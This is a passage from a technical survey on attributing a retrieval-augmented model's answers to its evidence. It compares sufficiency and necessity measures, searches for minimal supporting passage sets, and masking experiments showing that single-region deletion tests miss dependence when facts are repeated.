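A and E look completely different when few passages are left. When most are left, they are almost indistinguishable, for the same reason that comprehensiveness failed to separate them on the full input. The reader is the same in every row. Necessity also depends on whether deletions are correlated. If A and B are always kept or deleted together, with everything else at one half, A's necessity rises from 0.62 to 0.80. A necessity figure therefore means little unless the distribution is reported with it.

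Watson and colleagues' measure is more useful for a list of factors. The necessity of a list is the probability that at least one of its factors is present when the answer survives. For A alone, that is 16/26. For A and B as alternatives, it is 24/26, and adding "C and D together" raises it to 26/26. An evaluator looking for redundant evidence wants to know this number, which can be read as the share of surviving inputs that the list accounts for.

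They build such a list by setting a threshold for sufficiency and keeping the smallest factors that reach it. At 0.9, the plant example yields the three minimal sufficient subsets. At 0.85, C and D each qualify alone, with a sufficiency of 7/8. At 0.8, even the empty selection would qualify, because 81% of the random inputs keep the answer. So the threshold has to be well above the rate at which random inputs keep the answer.

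### Pearl's counterfactual probabilities

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation, defined necessity differently. For cases where the passage is present and the answer is given, his probability of necessity is the probability that the answer would not have been given without the passage. For cases where both are absent, his probability of sufficiency is the probability that adding the passage would have produced the answer.

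Pearl's necessity for A is 0 on the actual input, because the answer stays the same without A. If the other passages are random, as before, the necessity is 3/8, because all 16 inputs with A yield the answer and deleting A changes it in the six where nothing else supports it.

| Passage | Sufficiency (Watson) | Necessity (Watson) | Sufficiency (Pearl) | Necessity (Pearl) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.38 |
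| C | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| E | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Under Pearl's version, the town description scores zero for both necessity and sufficiency, because adding or deleting it never changes the answer. C, which is half of a chain, scores above zero. Pearl's version is clearly the better choice here for separating relevant passages from irrelevant ones.

Watson and colleagues show that Pearl's necessity is a kind of sufficiency in their framework: it measures how far the absence of a factor suffices for a different outcome. They point out that Pearl has no counterpart to their own necessity, which is the share of surviving cases that contain the factor. Their measure is suited to checking whether a list of evidence is complete, while Pearl's is suited to finding out what a deletion would do.

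Pearl's measure depends on the background too. A's necessity is 0.89 if each of the other passages stays with probability 0.1, but 0.02 if each stays with probability 0.9. Using the actual input is also a choice of background, and it gives every copy a necessity of zero.

Sampling the reader's answers at random adds a further complication. Galhotra and Halpern (2024), in *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks*, explain that counterfactual probabilities have a unique value when the inputs and background factors fix the outcome completely, but can take a range of values when a model gives only the probability of each outcome. In the original plant example, the reader answers "1974" with probability 0.96 with A and 0.95 without it. Given only these two probabilities, the chance that a run that gave "1974" with A would have given a different answer without it could be anywhere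 from about 0.010 to 0.052.

The bottom of that range is comprehensiveness divided by 0.96. Galhotra and Halpern get a single value, 0.05 here, by assuming that the outcomes under different settings are independent. They warn that this assumption isn't always appropriate, since a hidden factor may affect both outcomes. A random seed shared by the two runs would be such a factor. Every value in the range is tiny in this case, so the conclusion about A is the same. But when deleting a passage lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.5, the range is 0.44 to 0.56.

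### Combining the two requirements

If sufficiency misses the copies and necessity can miss part of a chain, an obvious idea is to require both. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) does this for models with numerical outputs. It defines both properties approximately, with a tolerance ε:

- A selection is ε-sufficient if the average prediction with the selection fixed, and everything else drawn from a reference distribution, is within ε of the original prediction.
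- A selection is ε-necessary if the average prediction with the selection replaced, and everything else fixed, is within ε of the baseline, which is the average prediction when everything is replaced.

This kind of necessity requires the prediction to fall to what the model would output without any of the evidence, so a changed answer alone is not enough.

For the plant, let "replaced" simply mean deleted. The original prediction is 0.96 and the baseline is 0.10. The gap in sufficiency is then the size of ERASER's sufficiency score, and the gap in necessity is 0.86 minus comprehensiveness. The combined objective is a weighted sum of the two gaps:

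combined gap = α × sufficiency gap + (1 − α) × necessity gap

The aim is to minimise this without exceeding a limit on the size of the selection. With α at one half, and assuming again that A, B and C together give 0.95, the results are:

| Selection | Sufficiency gap | Necessity gap | Combined gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.435 |
| A, B | at most 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.40 to 0.42 |
| A, B, C | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
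| A, B, C, D | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| E | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Lemma 4.1 of the paper shows that if the combined gap is ε, the sufficiency gap is at most ε/α and the necessity gap is at most ε/(1 − α). These bounds hold because neither gap can be negative. For A, B and C together, both gaps are at most 0.06. For A alone, the bound is 0.87, which is larger than the distance between the original prediction and the baseline and therefore too large to be informative.

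An uneven weight can hide this. With α at 0.9, A's combined gap is only 0.103, even though A is no more necessary than before.

Lemma 4.2 is an approximate version of the hitting-set rule. A sufficient set and a necessary set must share at least one feature if two conditions hold. First, ε is less than half the distance between the original prediction and the baseline. Second, either the sufficient set stays ε-sufficient or the necessary set stays ε-necessary, however many features are added to that set. The paper calls these stronger properties "super sufficient" and "super necessary".

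To see why, suppose the sets don't overlap and the sufficient one is super sufficient. Deleting the necessary set leaves the sufficient set in place, so the prediction stays within ε of the original. But because the deleted set is necessary, the prediction must also be within ε of the baseline. The original and the baseline would then be at most 2ε apart, which contradicts the first condition.

In the plant example, half the distance is 0.43. C and D together have a sufficiency gap of 0.06, and if adding passages never lowers the probability, any set that contains both has a sufficiency gap of at most 0.06. So any set with a necessity gap of at most 0.06 must include C or D. The set of A and B includes neither, and its necessity gap is 0.80. Super sufficiency is again the condition that rules out conflict. In the example with F, A alone is sufficient and B alone is necessary, and they don't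 overlap.

Requiring a selection to be both sufficient and necessary mostly adds text rather than resolving redundancy. Such a selection can't be smaller than the smallest necessary set, so it needs at least one passage from every separate route. The paper's Theorem 4.1 shows that if a sufficient set and a necessary set both have the stronger "super" properties, their union meets both requirements and is smaller than the sum of their sizes. The union is still at least as long as the longer of the two sets.

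The paper's experiment on brain scans shows the same pattern. The model was an image classifier trained to detect bleeding, and some scans had several bleeds, any one of which could justify a positive prediction. The sufficient selections marked one or two bleeds but never all of them. The necessary selections included at least part of every bleed, and sometimes covered them all completely. The combined selections were nearly identical to the necessary ones and larger than the sufficient ones.

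That is an improvement for a doctor who needs to see every bleed, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know which bleed the classifier relied on. The scans also show how weak this kind of necessity can be when the baseline is high. Masking every bleed in one scan lowered the prediction to about 0.64, the same as for an average image with no particular evidence in it, so the classifier would still have reported bleeding at an ordinary cut-off of 0.5.

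The combined objective also makes an odd selection for the plant. With a limit of three passages, it selects A, B and only one of the two passages needed for the subtraction. The selection {A, B, C} includes the year the plant closed, 1999, but not how long it ran. C is included only because deleting it breaks a route, and a user who doesn't know that would have no idea why it counts as evidence for 1974.

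### Combinations that nobody tested

Every definition so far assumes that the evaluator knows the reader's output for each relevant combination of passages. In practice, evaluators test only some combinations, and omitting the others can change which passages appear to matter.

*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) studies the related problem of when an engineer can remove a sensor or data field without changing any of a system's decisions. Here, a set of inputs is sufficient if it determines the decision in every situation the system may face, not just for one prediction. An input is relevant if changing it alone changes the decision in at least one of those situations.

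Simas proves that if every combination of input values can occur, there is exactly one minimal sufficient set, and it consists of all the relevant inputs. For the plant, that set is {A, B, C, D}. This is consistent with the three minimal sufficient subsets found earlier, because A is enough to explain the answer when A is present, but predicting the reader's behaviour on all 32 inputs requires knowing about B, C and D as well.

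When some combinations are missing, this uniqueness can disappear. Suppose two settings are always both on or both off, and the decision differs between the two cases. Either setting alone is then enough to predict the decision, but neither is relevant by the definition, because neither ever changes without the other. Two copies of a press release would behave this way if the search component always fetched them together.

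The effect can be large enough to matter for a real model. Simas examined a classifier of handwritten digits that divides each image into 16 blocks. On 510 test images, 11 blocks were enough to reproduce every prediction, but the classifier needed 15 when all possible combinations of block values were allowed. The four additional blocks were needed only for inputs outside the test set.

In the extreme case of leave-one-out testing on the plant example, the full input and the five inputs with one passage missing all yield "1974", so on this evidence no passage is relevant. The evaluator could instead compare the full input with one that contains only D and E, which doesn't yield the answer. A, B and C each differ between these two inputs, so each looks like a complete explanation by itself, even though C can't support the answer without D. D looks irrelevant because both inputs contain it.

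## Finding every minimal set of passages that supports the answer

An evaluator who wants to know which deletions would change an answer needs the full list of minimal sufficient subsets, but many searches stop at the first one. In the plant example, a search that stops at passage A misses B, and also misses the pair C and D, which together give the answer by subtraction.

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *What made you do this?*, describe a simple way to find multiple sufficient sets. Their procedure finds one, removes it from the input, and searches the rest, repeating until the remaining text no longer supports the answer. They applied it to words in reviews, pixels in images and letters in DNA sequences, but it works the same way for passages.

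### The sufficient input subsets procedure

1. Choose a threshold. An input supports the answer if it gives the answer at least this probability.
2. Try removing each passage in turn, and discard the one whose loss leaves the highest probability. Repeat until no passages are left.
3. Starting from an empty input, put the passages back in reverse order, beginning with the last one discarded, until the probability reaches the threshold. The passages now in the input are one sufficient set.
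4. Take that set out of the original input. If the rest still reaches the threshold, go back to step 2 with the rest. Otherwise stop.

The figures for the plant don't cover every combination of passages. Assume that adding a passage never lowers the probability, and that it is 0.95 both for A and B together and for A, B and C together. With a threshold of 0.8, the first pass could then go like this:

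| Passage discarded | Passages left | Probability of "1974" |
|---|---|---|
| E | A, B, C, D | 0.96 |
| D | A, B, C | 0.95 |
| C | A, B | 0.95 |
| B | A | 0.94 |
| A | none | 0.10 |

A goes back first and reaches 0.94 alone, so the first set is {A}.

The second pass starts from B, C, D and E. It removes B last, because every input with B scores at least 0.93 and, with A already gone, no input without B scores above 0.90. The second set is {B}. The third pass starts from C, D and E and removes E first, because removing C or D would cut the probability to 0.15. If it removes C next, only D is left. D alone scores only 0.15, so the procedure adds C back as well, and the third set is {C, D}. Only E, the town description, remains. It scores 0.10, so the search stops. Other values for the missing combinations could make the procedure find B before A, but it would still return the same three sets.

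Step 2 keeps removing passages until none are left, even after the probability falls below the threshold, because with some models the probability later recovers. Working backwards also helps with chains because the procedure tests C while D is still present.

### Guarantees and cost

Carter and colleagues prove that every set the procedure returns falls below the threshold if it loses any one member. This follows from step 2. When only C and D were left, the procedure discarded the passage whose removal did less damage, and even that lost the answer, so discarding the other would have lost it too.

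Each set is also the smallest sufficient one among the combinations tested in that pass, but a smaller sufficient set may exist among the untested combinations. Suppose three weak passages together give 0.95 and one strong passage alone gives 0.85. The procedure might discard the strong passage early, return the three weak ones, and find the strong one only in a later pass.

The other guarantee is that removing all the returned sets together lowers the probability below the threshold. If the empty input already reaches the threshold, neither guarantee applies and the procedure returns nothing. That is the right result for a reader that learned the plant's history in training.

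One pass over n passages takes n(n + 1)/2 runs of the reader, so the three passes above take 15 + 10 + 6 = 31. Testing every possible input would take 32, so the procedure isn't worth using on five passages. With 20 passages and the same three sets, the procedure takes 210 + 190 + 171 = 571 runs, while testing every combination takes 1,048,576. The number of runs grows in proportion to n²k, where k is the number of sets. If the evaluator tests all the candidates for each removal in parallel, the waiting time grows only in proportion to nk.

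Carter and colleagues also describe two cases in which the procedure returns exactly the right sets. Both assume groups of features that don't overlap, each of which reaches the threshold but would fall short without any one member:

- **OR:** the model's output is the highest of the groups' scores, so any group is enough. The procedure returns every group separately, strongest first.
- **AND:** the output is the lowest of the groups' scores, so the model needs them all. The procedure returns one set that contains every group.

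The plant example is close to the OR case, as its groups score 0.94, 0.93 and 0.90. A question about the combined workforce of three plants, with one passage on each, would be an AND case.

### From sufficient sets to a necessary set

Removing all the returned sets loses the answer, so their union is a necessary set. In the plant example, the union is {A, B, C, D}, but it isn't the smallest necessary set, because deleting A, B and C is enough to lose the answer.

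The search does give a range for the size of the smallest necessary set. The three returned sets don't overlap, so a necessary set needs at least three passages, and the smallest has three or four. With three separate chains of four passages each, the range would be three to 12.

An evaluator can shrink the union by deleting all of it, then restoring one passage at a time and deleting that passage again if the answer comes back. Restoring A or B brings back "1974", so both stay deleted. C can stay restored, but adding D to it brings the answer back, so D is deleted again. The deleted passages, {A, B, D}, are a minimal necessary set.

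### Sets that share a passage

Suppose the input has no A or B, but has a new passage G that also says the plant ran for 25 years. The minimal sufficient subsets are now {C, D} and {C, G}, which both include C, the passage with the closing date. If the procedure finds {C, D} first, it removes both passages, leaving only G and the town description. These can't support the answer, so the procedure stops without finding {C, G}. Its guarantees still hold, but it would be wrong to conclude that G is irrelevant.

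Carter and colleagues chose non-overlapping sets to limit computation and keep the list short enough to read. A more thorough search uses the link between sufficient and necessary sets. It deletes just enough passages to remove at least one from every set found so far, then checks whether the rest still support the answer. If they do, they contain a sufficient set that isn't on the list yet. In this example, the search starts with {C, D}. Without C, the remaining passages don't support the answer. Without D, they do, and the search finds {C, G} among them. The only way to break up both sets without deleting C is to delete both D and G. The remaining passages then don't support the answer, so the list is complete.

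However, a complete list can be very long. If an answer needs five facts and each appears in four different passages, those 20 passages contain 4⁵ = 1,024 minimal sufficient subsets, one for each way of choosing one passage per fact. A search for non-overlapping sets returns at most four of them. There are only five minimal necessary sets, each made up of the four passages that contain one fact, so listing the sets to delete is far easier in this case.

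Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* that the number of minimal sufficient subsets can grow exponentially even for decision trees, which are among the simplest classifiers. One image of a handwritten digit had 482,185,073,664 of them under the stricter definition, which requires the chosen features to guarantee the prediction whatever values the others take. Two that they picked out differed in many pixels, so seeing one gives little idea of the rest. They suggest reporting which features appear in every subset, which appear in at least one, and how often each appears.

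### The threshold and the method of removal

The procedure's results depend on the threshold:

| Threshold | Sets found in the plant example |
|---|---|
| 0.12 | {A}, {B}, {C}, {D} |
| 0.80 | {A}, {B}, {C, D} |
| 0.92 | {A}, {B} |
| 0.945 | {A, B} |

At a threshold of 0.12, the closing date counts as evidence for 1974 by itself. At 0.92, the subtraction no longer counts as sufficient, and {A, B} passes as a necessary set even though deleting it leaves the answer at 0.90. At 0.945, neither copy is quite enough alone, so two passages that state the same fact look like separate steps in one inference. An evaluator should therefore try several thresholds and trust sets that appear over a wide range, as {A}, {B} and {C, D} do here.

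The result also depends on how the evaluator removes text. Carter and colleagues replaced each missing feature with its average value, because replacing it with zero affected the predictions more. Passages have no average value, so an evaluator usually deletes them, which also moves the later passages forward. In a demonstration in *RAGE Against the Machine*, Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 2 7B, an early open model, to name the best of three tennis players from several documents with different rankings. It chose Roger Federer, but when they moved the first document to second place, it chose Novak Djokovic. Replacing a passage with irrelevant text of the same length keeps the others in place, but the new text can itself affect the reader's answer.

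Whether a set is sufficient also depends on the model. Carter and colleagues trained two kinds of neural network to similar accuracy on the same beer reviews and found that sets sufficient for one were typically insufficient for the other. An evaluator who changes the reader model therefore has to repeat the search.

### Alternative evidence in fact-checking

In fact-checking, the evidence supports a claim rather than an answer. FEVER, a fact-checking dataset from 2018, has groups of evidence from several annotators. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) write in *Minimal Evidence Group Identification for Claim Verification* that these groups may be redundant and that models train on their union. Merging {A}, {B} and {C, D} into {A, B, C, D} loses the information that A is enough alone, while C is enough only with D.

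Li and colleagues instead look for the smallest groups of sentences that fully support a claim. They ask a language model whether each sentence supports the claim fully, partly or not at all. If no sentence gives full support, they combine the partly supporting ones into pairs, then larger groups, skipping combinations found to be redundant using a second prompt. They stop at the first size that gives full support and return every fully supporting group of that size.

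For the plant, this method finds {A} and {B} at size one and stops, so it misses {C, D}. If the only passages are C, D and G, it can find both {C, D} and {C, G}, because they are the same size. Carter and colleagues' procedure can find {C, D} as well as {A} and {B}, but it can't find both {C, D} and {C, G}, because they share C.

They tested it with PaLM 2, a 2023 model from Google. On 528 claims from WiCE, a Wikipedia dataset, 64.0% of its top groups exactly matched a group that an annotator had marked, compared with 45.6% when the model chose the sentences directly. On 268 biomedical claims from SciFact, the figures were 59.1% and 24.3%. These figures measure agreement with annotators. Li and colleagues point out that annotators are good at finding one group but rarely find all of them.

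The method's weak point is recognizing partial support. If the model labels "the plant closed in 1999" as giving no support to "the plant opened in 1974", the method drops C and never tries it with D. PaLM 2 did worst on the partial-support label, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.464 out of 1 on WiCE and 0.085 on SciFact, although SciFact had only 42 such examples.

The search is also slow. Li and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. They recommend their method for building datasets rather than for live systems.

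### Searching for document sets that change the answer

RAGE, the tool that Rorseth and colleagues demonstrated on the tennis question, looks for small sets of documents that change a reader's answer. It can start from the full input and remove documents until the answer changes, or start from an empty input and add documents until the reader gives the target answer. Either way, it tries single documents, then pairs, and so on, starting at each size with the documents that seem most relevant, and stops at the first set that works.

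Removing documents in the plant example would take between 16 and 24 tests, because the search tries each passage alone and then every pair, all without success, before it reaches {A, B, C} or {A, B, D}. Adding documents would find {A} or {B} within four tests. RAGE therefore finds one necessary set and one sufficient set, each of the smallest possible size, but not the alternatives.

The follow-up, *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues, 2025), finds all the minimal sets. A retention rule lists documents whose presence always produces a given result, whatever else is in the input, and an omission rule lists documents whose absence always does. For the plant, the smallest retention rules for "1974" are the three minimal sufficient subsets, and the smallest omission rules for losing that answer are the two minimal necessary sets. Like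 deletion sufficiency, the rules still hold when documents conflict.

The search for retention rules starts with the full input and moves to smaller sets. When a set fails, the search skips its subsets, because no rule based on them can hold. Redundant evidence makes this shortcut nearly useless, because most combinations keep the answer. For the plant, the search still has to run 28 of the 32 inputs. In the worst case it has to run every combination, so the method suits a handful of documents but not 20.

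### Building one minimal set for training

Many systems select just one good set of passages, usually to give the reader a shorter input. *QUBO-Optimized Evidence Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering with Unconventional Solvers* (2026), for example, scores whole sets of passages on factors including redundancy and how well they cover the question. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) aims for sets that include at least one passage that supports a claim, if the search component found any.

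In *Context-Picker*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) train a model to pick a minimal set of passages that supports the answer. To make training examples, they retrieve passages for a question, have one model answer it using those passages, and have a second model check the answer against the known correct one. They then try removing passages one at a time, leaving each out if the answer is still correct without it, until removing any remaining passage would make the answer wrong.

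With redundant evidence, the result depends on the order of removal. If pruning tries to remove the plant passages in the order A, B, C, D, E, it discards A because B remains, then B because C and D remain, and ends with {C, D}. In reverse order, it ends with {A}. Zhu and colleagues describe every remaining passage as "empirically necessary", but the passages are necessary only once the alternatives have been removed. A trained selector that picks A when the example lists {C, D} gets no credit for coverage, even though A is a better answer to the question.

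The method still works fairly well for its purpose. On four of five question sets, its accuracy was 0.7 to 1.7 percentage points above the best competing method's. On the fifth, MultiFieldQA, the final training stage, which penalises extra passages more heavily, cut accuracy from 87.3% to 82.5%. Supplying the top five passages gave 85.7%. *AuthTrace* (2026) also reports that the smallest annotated set isn't always the best input, because surrounding text can help a model interpret a quotation or work out whom a pronoun refers to.

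The methods above return different sets on the two versions of the plant example:

| Method | Passages A, B, C, D, E | Passages C, D, E, G |
|---|---|---|
| Carter and colleagues | {A}, {B}, {C, D} | {C, D} or {C, G} |
| Li and colleagues | {A}, {B} | {C, D}, {C, G} |
| RAGE, adding documents | {A} or {B} | {C, D} or {C, G} |
| Retention rules | {A}, {B}, {C, D} | {C, D}, {C, G} |
| Zhu and colleagues | one set, depending on the order | one set, depending on the order |

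### Who decides that a set is sufficient

These methods also use different tests of sufficiency. Carter and colleagues check whether the model keeps its own decision, right or wrong. Zhu and colleagues check whether the answer is correct, and discard any question that the model gets wrong when given all the passages, so their method can't explain mistakes. Li and colleagues ask a judge whether the text supports the claim, without running the reader.

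The choice matters most when the reader already knows the answer, because every input then passes as sufficient. A good judge of support would reject an input that never mentions the date. But the judge's verdict doesn't show whether the reader would have found the answer in the text. For example, a judge might accept C and D even if the reader is too bad at subtraction to get the answer from them.

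A judge also has to consider the passages together. In *Inter-Passage Verification for Multi-evidence Multi-answer QA*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a question about which EU regulations apply to AI software. One passage describes the GDPR, a privacy law, as an EU regulation, and another mentions that the GDPR requires AI developers to get consent. Neither passage alone is enough to support the GDPR as an answer. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B read 200 passages one by one for each question in the QAMPARI dataset and list any answer with at least partial support. The model found 69.5% of the correct answers, but only 10.2% of its suggestions were right. Checking each suggestion against extra passages raised the share of suggestions that were right to 31.4%, but reduced the share of correct answers found to 60.2%.

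*SURE-RAG* (2026) describes a judge that labels a whole set of passages as supporting the answer, refuting it, or insufficient. The judge labels a set insufficient if it has missing links or unresolved conflicts. *Relevance Is Not Sufficiency* (2026) also judges whole sets, and warns that this is different from testing whether a system retrieved the annotated evidence. If the annotator marked only A, a system that retrieved B instead would fail the annotation test.

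### How passage count can mislead a judge

A judge can seem to recognise sufficient evidence when it is responding to something else, such as the number of passages. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) tested for this in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* using pairs of inputs, one with sufficient evidence and one without. A judge's score is the share of pairs in which it ranks the sufficient input higher, so guessing gives about 0.5.

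Choosing whichever input had more passages scored 0.891 on IIRC, a set of questions whose evidence is spread over several texts. The same rule scored 0.563 on NeoQA, where the number of passages varies widely for other reasons. It scored exactly 0.500 on HotpotQA, where a needed passage was replaced with an irrelevant one instead of deleted, so the counts were always equal.

Their own judge, RINSE, combines three small models and scored 0.926 on IIRC, against 0.813 for GPT-6 Luna, a 2026 OpenAI model that they asked directly whether the evidence was sufficient. But on the 414 IIRC pairs with equal numbers of passages, RINSE scored 0.773 and GPT-6 Luna 0.774. RINSE's lead on this dataset therefore seems to come mostly from pairs of unequal size, even though it includes a correction for size. (GPT-6 Luna gave only yes-or-no labels, and each tie counted as half, which probably lowered its scores.)

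A judge biased toward longer inputs is a serious problem in a search for minimal sets, because the search compares larger inputs with smaller ones at every step. Such a judge would accept all five plant passages and might reject A alone, so the "minimal" sets would be too large.

Swapping passages instead of deleting them keeps the number of passages constant but can introduce other clues. In the HotpotQA pairs, the irrelevant passage usually shared fewer important words with the question, and a rule based only on this overlap scored 0.941. Adding the same 20 passages to both inputs cut the rule's score to 0.510, but a classifier given the passages without the question still scored 0.743.

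Using the reader's own behaviour avoids the need for a separate judge, but readers often answer even when the evidence is missing. Chen, Hua and Xiao told 12 models to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer, and the models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of those questions. An evaluator who uses the reader should therefore check that it gives the same answer as before and that it doesn't give that answer on an empty input.

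## Removing every copy of a fact at once

Searching for every minimal sufficient subset can take hundreds of runs of the reader. An evaluator who only wants to know whether the answer depends on one fact can instead use set-level removal, which means finding every place in the input that states the fact and deleting them all together. This takes one extra run of the reader, plus the work of finding the copies.

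Set-level removal removes every copy of a fact, but not other ways to derive it. With all five plant passages in the input, the reader can still get the answer by subtraction after both A and B are deleted.

Yuan and colleagues measured how much it matters to remove every copy of a fact at once in long PDFs with charts and tables, where a sentence often repeats a number from a chart.

### Fact units and equivalent evidence sets

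Yuan and colleagues split each question into fact units, the separate facts needed to work out the answer. A question that asks for one figure has one fact unit, and a question about a ratio has two. They exclude questions such as how many line plots a report contains, because no particular place in the document holds the answer.

An instance of a fact is a region of the document that establishes it without help from other regions. Benchmark annotators usually mark one or a few instances as the correct evidence, and any other instance is a copy:

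- A **strict copy** gives the same value for the same thing, such as "fully 92%" for "92%".
- A **loose copy** supports the same conclusion less precisely, such as "about a third" for 33%.

Regions that establish a fact only together are a "combination" and don't count as copies of it. A pointer such as "see page 16" doesn't count as a copy either. Yuan and colleagues separately label annotated regions that state no required fact, such as some table captions.

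The equivalent evidence set of a fact u contains the annotated instances and the strict copies:

E(u) = {annotated instances of u} ∪ {strict copies of u}

One example question is what share of voters saw more mudslinging than in past elections. The answer is 92%, and the annotators marked a chart on page 7. The same number appears in the text on page 7 and in a chart and a sentence on page 34, so the equivalent set has four members.

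In the plant example, A and B each state that the plant opened in 1974, so the equivalent set for that fact is {A, B}. C and D are outside the set because they give the opening year only when combined. Suppose the only passages are C, D and G, where G repeats the running time in D. The answer then depends on two facts, the closing date, with the set {C}, and the running time, with the set {D, G}. Deleting all of either set removes the answer.

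These two sets are also the minimal necessary sets of that input. This holds whenever the reader has only one way to derive the answer, no passage states two of the required facts, and adding passages never makes the reader's answer worse. Under these conditions, an evaluator can find the necessary sets by listing the copies of each fact, without first searching for sufficient subsets.

### Three questions about one region

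Yuan and colleagues separate three questions that evaluators often confuse. Here they are for passage A, when the input is A and B:

| Question | What to delete | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is this region necessary? | A | No, the probability stays at 0.93 |
| Does the answer depend on the fact? | A and B | Yes, the probability falls to 0.10 |
| Which instance did the reader use? | No deletion settles this | Unknown |

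Region A is unnecessary, but that doesn't show that the answer is independent of the document or that citing A is wrong. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), which removes one piece of information at a time and checks whether the answer changes, similarly distinguishes dependence from "internal reliance". By its definition, information that reinforces an answer the model would give anyway has no influence.

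### How often documents repeat a fact

Yuan and colleagues examined two benchmarks. MMLongBench-Doc has questions about long PDFs, with the evidence pages marked. In MMDocRAG, a model receives 15 or 20 candidate "quotes", which can be text or images, and must cite the ones that support its answer.

In MMLongBench-Doc, 19.5% of 154 questions had a strict copy of a required fact outside the annotated location (95% confidence interval 14.0% to 26.4%), and 14.9% of the questions had such a copy for every required fact. In MMDocRAG, 28.1% of 196 questions had a quote outside the annotated set that supplied a required fact.

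Copies were most common in documents that summarise and restate. In a larger sample from MMLongBench-Doc, 14 of 26 questions on financial reports had a copy, compared with 1 of 24 on tutorial slides. Of the 30 questions with copies in the main sample, 16 had a copy in a different form from the annotated evidence, usually a sentence that restated a chart. A search for duplicated text would miss many of these.

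Claude, a language model, did all the annotation, so the estimates depend heavily on a check by two people, who re-annotated 60 questions without seeing its labels. They confirmed strict copies in 28 of the 30 questions where Claude had found them, and judged the copies in the other two to be loose. But both found copies in four of the 30 questions that Claude had labelled copy-free. Correcting for these errors raises the rates to 30–33% for MMLongBench-Doc and 34–36% for MMDocRAG. The correction is imprecise because it relies on only 15 questions labelled copy-free per benchmark.

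An earlier development sample of 54 questions from MMLongBench-Doc had a rate of 42.6%, more than twice that of the main sample. Yuan and colleagues couldn't fully explain the gap, but they suggest the labelling may have been more inclusive while they were still settling the rules.

Cho and Lee (2026), in *RARE*, a framework for building retrieval tests, measured redundancy across whole collections of documents. They had a language model split each passage into single facts, used text similarity to find facts in other passages that might match, and asked a model whether each pair was equivalent. The share of facts that also appeared in another passage was:

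| Collection | Facts repeated elsewhere |
|---|---|
| Company annual reports | 63.2% |
| Patents | 49.7% |
| US federal law | 25.1% |
| Wikipedia | 1.4% |

The annual reports came from only six technology companies over two years, so some repetition was inevitable. Cho and Lee's human check of 480 items covered their filtering of facts and questions, but not the equivalence labels. Still, labelling errors are unlikely to explain the large difference between Wikipedia and the other three. A deletion test that works well on questions about Wikipedia may therefore fail on a company's own files.

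### The masking experiment

Yuan and colleagues tested how copies of a fact affect deletion tests by covering parts of pages with grey boxes and asking the question again. They used 56 facts with a copy on another page, and 98 controls whose key number or phrase appeared only in the annotated location. Each input had six pages, including the annotated page and any page with a copy. The rest were distractors chosen with BM25, a standard keyword-search formula.

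They tested two small open models that read page images, a small text-only model that read the extracted text, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. The percentages below are shares of the questions that each model answered correctly with nothing masked:

| Result | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B | GPT-6.1 Sol | Qwen3-4B (text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of correct answers with copies | 29 | 26 | 32 | 25 |
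| Survive masking of annotated location | 86.2% | 76.9% | 93.8% | 76.0% |
| Survive masking of all instances | 31.0% | 30.8% | 53.1% | 20.0% |
| Dependence missed by the single test | 55.2% | 46.2% | 40.6% | 56.0% |
| Controls that survive masking | 15.7% | 20.4% | 33.3% | 11.4% |

For example, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered 29 of the questions whose supporting fact appeared more than once. It still answered 25 of these correctly when only the annotated location was masked, but only nine when every copy was masked. In the 16 cases where it failed only after every copy was masked, a single-region test would make the evidence look unnecessary even though the answer depended on the fact.

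For the text-only model, masking only the copies also left 76.0% of the answers correct. It could usually answer from whichever location remained.

Covering so much of a page might confuse a model regardless of what the boxes hide. To check this, the researchers covered random lines with the same total area, which changed only 3.7% to 10.1% of answers. They also read all 16 of the Qwen2.5-VL cases and confirmed that the answers were wrong after full masking, including one that changed from 92 to 72. Most of the nine answers that stayed the same did so because the value was still visible in a logo, chart or picture, or because a long title appeared elsewhere.

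### How strong the evidence is

The controls also test the masking. If the annotated location is the only place that states a fact, masking it should usually make a model lose the answer. Before running the models, Yuan and colleagues decided that at most 20% of controls should survive masking, excluding those that a model could answer without the document. Qwen2.5-VL (14.0%) and the text model (11.6%) passed. InternVL3 (20.4%) and GPT-6.1 Sol (28.4%) failed, so by their rule the masking isn't validated for those two models.

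When they read the surviving controls, they found that the fact was still somewhere in the input for eight of InternVL3's 11 and 14 of GPT-6.1 Sol's 19. Excluding those controls lowers the survival rates to 6.5% and 9.4%. They excluded them after seeing the results, which normally weakens a defence. But an answer that survives because the fact is still visible would survive both masks, so this flaw makes the single-region test look better than it is. The failed check therefore gives little reason to doubt the main result.

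The small sample is a bigger problem, because each model contributes only 25 to 32 correct answers with copies. The 95% interval for the missed share runs from 22.6% to 59.4% for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 37.5% to 76.0% for the text model. The full set of questions was also not a random sample. On the 81 inputs that did come from the main random sample, the missed share was similar, at 40.0% to 54.5%, but with only 10 to 14 answers per model. The effect is clearly large, but its exact size is uncertain.

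The experiment also guarantees that the input contains a copy, which isn't always true in practice. For half of the 48 questions with a copy on another page, a BM25 search returned both the annotated page and a copy in its top five results.

If 19.5% of questions have a copy and a single-region test misses the dependence in 41% to 56% of those cases, the test would mislead an evaluator about roughly 8% to 11% of correct answers when the reader receives the whole document. With five retrieved pages, the figure is about half that. For financial reports, where 54% of questions had a copy, it would be 22% to 30% with the whole document. This assumes that the test fails equally often for every kind of document, which nobody has checked.

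### Finding the copies automatically

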